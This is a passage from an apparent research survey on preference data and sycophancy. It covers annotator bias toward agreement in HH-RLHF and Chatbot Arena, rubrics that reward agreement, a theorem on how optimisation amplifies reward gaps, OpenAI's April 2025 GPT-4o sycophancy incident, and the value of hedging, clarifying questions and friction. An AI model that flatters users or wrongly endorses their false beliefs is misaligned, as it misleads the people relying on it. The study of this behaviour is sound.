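| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user themselves | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong when the user is right and weak when the user is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Most people would want annotators to choose that way. Chatbot Arena has the opposite pattern, and its largest gap in this table is on invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreement on those claims.

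The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters leaned towards the less agreeable reply. When users made a valid claim and seemed closed to disagreement, it was +21.8. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

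The grader's labels also identify pairs in which only one reply commits an error. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen reply wrongly agreed with the user in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 8.8%, so voters picked the wrongly agreeing reply about 55% of the time in these pairs. For inappropriate pushback, the figures were 2.2% and 6.3%, so voters picked the reply that wrongly challenged the user only about 26% of the time. They disliked being wrongly corrected far more than they liked being wrongly endorsed. A reward model trained on these votes could easily learn to penalize corrections in general.

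Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the idea that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They see a narrower risk. When a dataset contains mostly valid claims, annotators have good reason to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their preferences could learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly. They also report that the gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate, which fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena.

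The large gap on invalid moral claims, 23.4 points, also needs care. It is not adjusted for length or formatting. Some of it may reflect Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals, if the less agreeable reply was often a refusal or a lecture. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 pairs, and at that size a gap would be uncertain by roughly 13 points either way.

The overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies, ranging from +1.5 to +10.2. But any two of the three graders chose the same reply as more agreeable, or both chose neither, in only 54% to 61% of reply pairs. Random grading errors make a real preference look weaker, as randomly flipped labels do.

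The differences between datasets may also come from the annotators' role. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own questions, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the request were theirs. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study how values differ. Nationality alone doesn't explain its small gap, because among its American annotators the gap was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims about the user.

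### Rubrics that reward agreement by accident

Many developers now replace human annotators with a language model that scores replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for a pleasant quality such as empathy can reward agreement without anyone intending it.

Twenty values were chosen because they seemed most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They came from a set of 3,602 labels for values that AI assistants express in real conversations. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewards replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a suppressed rubric, which prioritises its opposite.

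The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO for 1,000 steps. They tested the trained models on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement with a harmful or distorted claim. In one message, a student three days from a college deadline has built an application essay around a dubious statistic and asks whether the approach is right.

| Training rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
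|---|---|
| Emphasises the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The difference between emphasis and suppression was 2.95 percentage points, and its direction was the same for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 5.98 points. The average difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

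The team chose the values for their link to agreement, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how common it is. With 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. About a third of the 2.95 points comes from the suppressed rubrics lowering agreement below the neutral level.

### Agreement that depends on the conversation

Sycophancy can also increase without new training. In the same study, 14 models answered the test messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, and a profile of someone else changed it little. The increase was much smaller when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions came between the profile and the message.

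The differences between models were far larger than the effect of any user profile. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles describe invented users with unusually clear preferences, so the effect is probably smaller for real users. The range across models still shows that a commercial chat model need not be very sycophantic, regardless of what its annotators preferred.

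### How optimisation multiplies a reward gap

A rubric or a set of labels affects the model only through the scores it produces. Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimising a policy against fixed scores makes sycophancy more common. They start from the formula for the best RLHF policy, which weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalises by $Z$. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so optimisation gets stronger as their β rises and as this one falls.)

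Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance theorem states that

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to get above-average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ among the replies that the reference model would produce. Sycophancy then increases, and if the covariance is negative it decreases. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also take the form

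$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the reference model's probability of agreeing, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the replies that agree and those that don't.

In the Great Wall example, the reference model agrees with probability 0.20. Suppose a biased reward model scores agreement at 1 and everything else at 0, with β = 1. Then $m_1$ = 2.718, $m_0$ = 1 and $Z$ = 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 = 1.344. The probability of agreement rises by 0.16 × 1.718/1.344 = 0.20, to 0.40.

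If the reference model had agreed with probability 0.01, the same reward would raise this only to 0.027. Shapira and colleagues infer that there is little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident in the right answer whatever the user believes. However, a low initial probability of agreement limits the increase only when optimisation is weak. The reward multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/\beta}$ from any starting point, so at β = 0.1 it would take agreement from 0.01 to 0.996.

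The same analysis applies to best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N replies from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, an agreeing reply is selected whenever at least one of the N replies agrees. With 16 samples, an agreeing reply is selected 97% of the time if each reply has a 0.20 probability of agreeing, and 15% of the time if that probability is 0.01.

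### Average scores and extreme scores

When β is large, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of averages:

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing replies have a higher average score than other replies. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average score the mean reward gap.

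As optimisation gets stronger, its result depends more on the highest scores and less on the average. Adapting one of the paper's examples, suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of the other replies score 0 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually good corrections, score 5. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the average favours agreement. With stronger optimisation (lower β), the probability of agreement first rises from 0.20 to 0.27 at β = 2, then falls to 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.008 at β = 0.5 as the rare corrections outweigh the other replies. If the rare high scorers were agreeing replies instead, a reward model that favoured correction on average could still produce a sycophantic policy.

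### From biased labels to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues study mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, because only pairs that differ in agreement can show whether annotators prefer agreement. They define the bias for a prompt as the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing reply. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this bias equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting replies.

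The bias can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09. Very weak optimisation would then reduce agreement. At β = 1, agreement would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, because training removes the worst agreeing replies and makes the rest more likely.

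A reward model that fits the labels imperfectly may also fail to reproduce the annotators' bias toward agreement. The theorem for this case guarantees a positive gap only if the bias exceeds an allowance for error. If the annotators' and reward model's probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22, which corresponds to annotators choosing agreement about 55% of the time. A smaller bias could disappear or even reverse in the fitting.

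It is still unclear why annotators would lean towards agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, and that using independent annotators would make models less sycophantic. The Meta results can't settle this, because annotators in all three datasets judged the replies from the user's position to some extent.

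### Reward gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the team generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 replies.

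Correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?".

The team also didn't control for tone or length across the two sets of replies, so some of the gaps may reflect style. Some prompts are poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct.

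Next, the team applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training. Larger values of N made the selected replies more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The team used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the replies, so some match was likely. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on replies written on request also predicts how selection affects sycophancy in a model's ordinary replies.

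A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point over the full set of prompts. This can happen even though reward models favour correction on most of them. If a model started out agreeing 20% of the time and strong optimisation led it to agree on exactly the prompts where the reward favours agreement, it would end up agreeing 30% to 40% of the time. This may not be what happened with the PPO model, which a separate project had trained and released.

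### A penalty for agreement

If a reward gap causes the increase, subtracting the gap should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that works. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing reply, where

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example, λ = log 2.718 = 1, which exactly cancels the reward for agreeing, so the probability of agreeing stays at 0.20. When the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. The resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. It keeps everything the model has learned about which corrections are better.

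The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training stays equally sycophantic. The penalty also requires a way to identify, during training, which users are wrong and which replies agree with them. If the detector misses subtle agreement, the model would learn to agree subtly. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt in which the user is wrong would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty shared by all such prompts.

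Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who estimated agreement from a reward model's internal activations and subtracted it from the score. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

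OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect, which fits the Meta results on user profiles.

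A change in weights like this can change which reply gets the higher reward even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, while the ratings score the agreeing reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing reply leads by 0.2, so optimisation now makes agreeing replies more likely. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the message, the condition under which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy.

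OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as its training signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users in trials comparing it with the old version liked it, and the company released it. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement, and that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. Users also gave the ratings to single replies, so the episode is only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

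### Whether small gaps can cause large changes

The Meta study found weak preferences for agreement, while Shapira and colleagues describe a mechanism that can make it much more common. A rough calculation shows that both can be right. Take the pairs in which only one reply had inappropriate agreement, and assume that a reward model learns exactly the score gap those choices imply. Assume also that replies differ in nothing else, that training reaches the best policy, and that the model wrongly agrees with probability 0.20 beforehand:

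| Dataset | Wrongly agreeing reply wins | Implied score gap | Probability afterwards, β = 1 | Probability afterwards, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.9% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.3% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Community Alignment | 50.4% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

With strong optimisation, a preference that an annotator would hardly notice is enough to make wrongly agreeing with the user the usual reply. This depends heavily on the dataset, though. Community Alignment's labels would have almost no effect, so human labels don't by themselves cause the amplification.

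Training can change how often a model agrees with users even when the average reward gap between agreement and correction is zero. Suppose the reward is 1 point higher for agreement on half of all prompts and 1 point higher for correction on the other half. At β = 0.1, the model would agree almost always on the first half and almost never on the second, and its overall agreement rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. In both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the gap is positive for some kinds of claim and negative for others, so the overall average is a poor guide to what training would do.

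These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. In real pairs, the correction is often the more accurate or useful reply, and a reward model that scores such replies higher will offset some of the preference for agreement. Real training also stops well short of the theoretical optimum. In Meta's rubric experiment, the researchers chose values for their tendency to reward agreement, but 1,000 steps of training produced a difference of only about 3 points.

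Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the three datasets but didn't train models on them, so the effect of these labels on a trained model's behaviour remains untested. Movva and colleagues' experiment with refusals suggests a way to test it. A researcher could reverse the labels on pairs where the chosen reply wrongly agrees with the user, train one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones, and compare how often each corrects a user who is wrong.

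## Expressing uncertainty, asking questions and reflective replies

Besides agreeing with the Great Wall message or correcting it, a model can reply reflectively. A reflective reply, as the term is used here, contains at least one of four acts that an observer can check for. Each has an empty look-alike:

| Act | Example | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | "Nobody can see the Wall from the Moon. I'm less sure about low orbit." | "I may be wrong, so please consult an expert." |
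| Weighing more than one side | "A myth makes a lively opening, but some listeners will remember it as fact." | "There are many views on this." |
| Asking a clarifying question | "Do you need a true fact, or a myth to knock down?" | "Could you tell me more?" |
| Restating the request before advising | "You want a first line that conveys the size of the Wall." | "I understand. Great idea!" |

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every reply, the phrase doesn't help the reader decide which replies to check. Reply length is a separate matter, since a clarifying question may take one sentence and a comparison of two options may take a paragraph.

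### What the labels reward

The WIMHF results cover several of these acts, with length held constant. As before, the changes in win rate are in percentage points:

| Dataset | Property of the reply | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of giving a specific answer | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
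| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving advice | +3 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Has specific details, such as targeted questions or concrete suggestions | +6 | 5% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
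| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask the user follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

(Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference data for training open models.)

Movva and colleagues write that HH-RLHF annotators consistently disliked uncertainty and clarifying questions. They warn that a model may learn to avoid any uncertainty, when the annotators only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. The evidence about uncertainty is fairly strong, although the feature does not separate an honest "I don't know" from evasion. A reply with more of either wins about 43% of the time.

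The results on questions are less consistent. Direct advice gains 7 points over clarifying questions, but another feature with nearly the opposite description also gains 3 points. Replies that avoid a generic "tell me more" do slightly better, as do replies with targeted questions. Annotators may have disliked empty questions but accepted useful ones. Some of the smaller effects may also be noise, since only 15 of the 24 HH-RLHF features had a statistically significant effect.

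PRISM annotators disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take a stance. Movva and colleagues infer that people wanted the model to engage with the topic in a balanced way. But leaving out one side's arguments had no measurable effect (0 points, in 12% of pairs), so the annotators may have been responding to a balanced tone more than to balanced content.

None of the HH-RLHF or PRISM features describes restating the user's request. These results therefore can't show whether annotators like it.

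### Overconfidence in earlier models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, expressed confidence on multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. When prompted to express one or the other, the models used confident phrases more often than hedges. Confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, so hedging was a sign of lower accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

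There is evidence that preference training discourages hedging. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF hedged more often than they used confident phrases, while the RLHF versions used confident phrases more often. When a public reward model scored answers to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with a confident phrase 0.82, and answers with a hedge −1.86.

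The preference data behind that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. In direct comparisons, annotators picked hedged text about 9% less often than plain text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers implies that the plain answer would win 99.7% of the time. The capital-city answers were very short, so little besides the hedge could affect the score, but the reward model's penalty was still far larger than the human preference.

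The comparison also doesn't control for accuracy. If hedged replies in the preference data were wrong more often, as they were in the multiple-choice test, annotators may have rejected them for being wrong.

Removing hedges can harm users even if annotators like the result. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening of an assistant's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on both plain and confident statements nearly 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of hedged answers. In a longer version with feedback, one group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the next 30 rounds, where the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, that group made the right decision 86% of the time. A group that had seen five correct answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people.

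### Fewer questions, at different moments

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied how speakers check that they understand each other. They counted three acts: asking for clarification of something already said, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. They suggest telling the two kinds of question apart by putting "OK" in front. If the result sounds odd, as in "OK, do you mean the Moon?", the question is probably a clarification.

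Researchers took 300 human conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charity donations, and had GPT-3.5 write an alternative to each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the same conversation up to that point. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the three acts.

They also compared a Mistral model that had only had supervised fine-tuning with one that had also had DPO. "Match" measures how well the model's use of an act coincided with the human's at the same point in the conversation (0 is chance and 100 is perfect):

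| Act, in emotional support | Human rate | Rate without DPO | Rate with DPO | Match without DPO | Match with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 12.4 | 9.8 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes these acts, but in this comparison only follow-up questions became rarer. The match was lower for all three acts, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for a general decline is weak. Prompting could also change how often the model used these acts. When the prompt encouraged GPT-3.5 to use them, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, more often than the human supporters did.

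Both studies used models from 2023, so we can't infer from their rates how often models released in 2025 or 2026 hedge or ask questions. The WIMHF analysis is from 2025, but it covers the labels, not the models trained on them.

### Judging a question after its answer

An annotator comparing the correction with the question sees an opening line in only one of the two replies. The benefit of the question appears only after the user answers it.

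Suppose ten people send the Great Wall message. Seven want a true opening, and three plan to state the myth and then debunk it. Correcting the claim suits the first seven. If the model asks first and then uses each person's answer well, it might satisfy nine. Asking therefore has the better record when judged two turns later, even though the question looks incomplete when judged immediately.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, turned this idea into a labelling method. They used factual questions to which different annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one that a separate user wanted. The labelling then has four steps:

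1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulated user who wants a particular answer replies to it.
3. A second model uses the reply to give that user a final answer.
4. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer.

With $k$ users, where user $i$ wants answer $y_i$ and receives $\hat y_i$, the score is

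$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

For a direct answer, $\hat y_i$ is the same for everyone. In the example, the question scores 0.9 and the correction 0.7, so the question becomes the chosen response. If all ten people wanted a true opening and both responses led to one, both would score 1.0. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers that it found:

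| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with labels from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with labels from simulated turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with labels from simulated turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

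Labels from simulated turns beat those from the reward model by 4 to 6 points. Both systems always ask, so the comparison is about which questions are most useful. It doesn't test the suspicion that motivated the work, that annotators who judge a single turn prefer a presumptuous answer over a question.

The two sets of labels differ in information as well as timing. The simulated-turn labels use the correct answers, which the reward model does not have access to. The simulated user is also given the answer it is meant to seek. Zhang and colleagues discarded its replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can still hint strongly at it. This may help explain why asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions. For Llama 2, they rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3.

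Learning when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 system that could either ask or answer answered directly 44% of the time. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched human judgments of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when the question was unambiguous and its answer was right (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices). Zhang and colleagues argue that what is ambiguous for a model may differ from what is ambiguous for a person, so human judgments may be the wrong standard. Even so, the system's overall F1 was less than a point above that of random choices.

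### Longer look-ahead and whole conversations

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. Unlike answers to factual questions, a counsellor's replies can't be checked against a known answer. A Llama 2 model played the therapist, and GPT-3.5 played patients who smoked or had obesity.

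At each turn, the therapist model proposed several replies. For each one, the simulation ran five messages ahead, three from the patient and two from the therapist. GPT-3.5 then scored each extended conversation with two questionnaires. The reply that led to the highest score became the chosen response and the one that led to the lowest score the rejected response, provided that the scores differed by at least 0.1. A second version scored the conversation immediately after each reply. Both versions went through seven rounds of new pairs and DPO. These are the scores of the best model from each, over 96 simulated patients:

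| | Before training | No look-ahead | Five messages ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session satisfaction | 3.52 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Working alliance | 3.39 | 3.59 | 3.78 |
| Average of the two | 3.45 | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Turns per conversation | 43.7 | 38.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement came without look-ahead. The extra gain from look-ahead was statistically significant only for working alliance, the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist. The look-ahead version had the higher average in all seven rounds, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the rounds weren't independent because each built on the one before.

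Nobody counted questions or restatements, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean the therapist became more reflective. On one item in the working-alliance questionnaire, therapists score higher if they "took charge of the conversation". GPT-3.5 also played the patients, labelled the pairs and graded the final models, and Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to tailor its responses to such a judge.

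In a game, a program can check the outcome. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, trained Llama 3.1 models on conversational games such as Taboo, where one player describes a word without using certain other words. They built preference pairs in two ways. Dialogue-level pairs set a whole successful game against a whole unsuccessful one with the same start. Turn-level pairs set a single turn from a successful game against an alternative with the same history. The score multiplies the share of games that a model played by the rules by the quality of its play:

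| Training | 8B, familiar games | 8B, new games | 70B, familiar games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Imitating successful games | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | not run | not run |

DPO with turn-level pairs did slightly better than DPO with dialogue-level pairs in every column, but it had almost nine times as many pairs. Both did worse than imitation alone. Horst and colleagues suggest overfitting or likelihood displacement as the cause. GRPO, which learned from games that the model played during training, improved play on new games most for the 8B model.

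Labels based on the final outcome can misjudge individual turns. A player may ask an excellent question and still lose because of a later mistake, and a dialogue-level pair then penalizes the question too. Turn-level pairs compare single messages, but Horst and colleagues had to assume that every turn in a successful game was a good one, which is false if a player made a mistake and then repaired it.

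A developer can also score the reflective reply itself, without simulating what follows. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewrites of how people explain bad events, such as changing "this failure proves I'm worthless" to a less self-critical explanation. A language model scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how far it shifted the explanation, how well it avoided catastrophising, and how coherent and constructive it was. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites formed the DPO pairs. This method avoids errors by a simulated user, but the score doesn't measure whether the rewrite would help the person who reads it.

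### When users want a direct answer

Annotators may understand what a question could lead to and still reject it, because questions take time and many requests have an obvious meaning. Shaikh and colleagues note that a system that asks or acknowledges at every turn would be irritating.

A simple rule shows when a well-informed user would still choose the direct answer. Let $p_{\mathrm{ask}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{direct}}$ be the chances of ending up with a suitable reply, and let $c$ be how much of that chance the user would give up to avoid the extra exchange. The question is worth asking if

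$$p_{\mathrm{ask}} - c > p_{\mathrm{direct}}$$

In the Great Wall example, the question is worth asking if $c$ is below 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A user in a hurry might set $c$ at 0.3 and prefer the correction, knowing the consequences. Zhang and colleagues' tie rule is equivalent to setting $c$ just above zero. Labels from simulated turns therefore depend on how much the developer chooses to value the user's time.

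Researchers could test whether real annotators are short-sighted by having the same people choose between a direct answer and a question twice, first immediately and then after continuing both conversations themselves in random order. Some requests should be ambiguous and others clear. If people still preferred the direct answer when the request was ambiguous, that would be evidence that they really want direct answers. If they switched to the question for ambiguous requests but not for clear ones, their first labels were probably short-sighted.

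The second label would have its own problems. In hindsight, people would overrate a direct answer that happened to match what they meant, and they may forget the effort of answering a question once it has helped. A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Researchers could assign people to a model trained on one kind of label or the other, then measure how often they got what they needed, how long it took and whether they came back.

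A test of preferences about uncertainty should have annotators compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they hedge. Annotators would choose once before learning whether the answer was right and once afterwards. If the answer was wrong and they still preferred the unhedged version, that would show a taste for confident language, whereas switching to the hedged version would suggest that they had first lacked the information to value the hedge.

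Some annotators may have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that annotation responses often reflect no genuine preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the responses. If half of the HH-RLHF annotators had chosen at random, the 14-point penalty for uncertainty would imply a 28-point penalty among the rest. Repeating some pairs, as Keswani and colleagues did, would help identify such annotators.

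These tests need real people because the developer's prompt and training data determine how much annoyance simulated users express at an extra question. Simulated users can still show whether the question leads to the right answer.

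## Friction that prompts collaborators to think again

A clarifying question helps when the model doesn't know what the user wants. When several people are solving a problem together, the obstacle may instead be a disagreement or an assumption nobody has checked, and a reply can help by slowing them down. Researchers at Colorado State University and Brandeis University call this friction, and the Colorado State group has used preference pairs to train models to create it.

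### A disagreement over four cards

The main example is the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Players must choose the smallest set of cards they need to turn over to test the rule.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 can break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

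Suppose one player wants to turn over only the A card, while another thinks the 4 matters too. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) calls this a frictive state, in which participants hold conflicting beliefs about something relevant to the task. The paper calls the state functionally frictive if the conflict holds up the task or puts it at serious risk.

A friction intervention is an utterance that leads participants to re-examine a belief without giving them the solution. For example, "What could be on the back of the 4 that would break the rule?" prompts participants to think about the 4 without telling them whether it matters. "Turn over the A and the 7" would end the disagreement, but participants could obey it without understanding why. "Are you sure?" invites reflection but doesn't point to the belief in question.

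The definition of a frictive state leaves out groups that agree on a wrong answer. If every player wants to turn over the A and the 4, there is no conflict to detect, but this group needs the question about the 4 at least as much as a group that disagrees.

### Intervening as an action

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, use a broader definition that also covers conversations with a single user. For them, a frictive intervention is any deliberate act that temporarily holds up a task in order to reduce the risk of error or harm. They distinguish six classes, shown here with invented replies to the Great Wall message:

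| Class | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Get missing information | "Do you need a true fact, or a myth to knock down?" |
| Verification | Check an assumption or a source | "Where did you read that?" |
| Challenge | Question a false premise | "Nobody can see the Wall from the Moon." |
| Redirection | Replace an ill-posed task with a better one | "Shall we open with its length instead?" |
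| Refusal | Block a harmful or improper action | "I won't present that as a fact." |
| Meta-dialogue | Make the model's own limits explicit | "I can't check what astronauts see from low orbit." |

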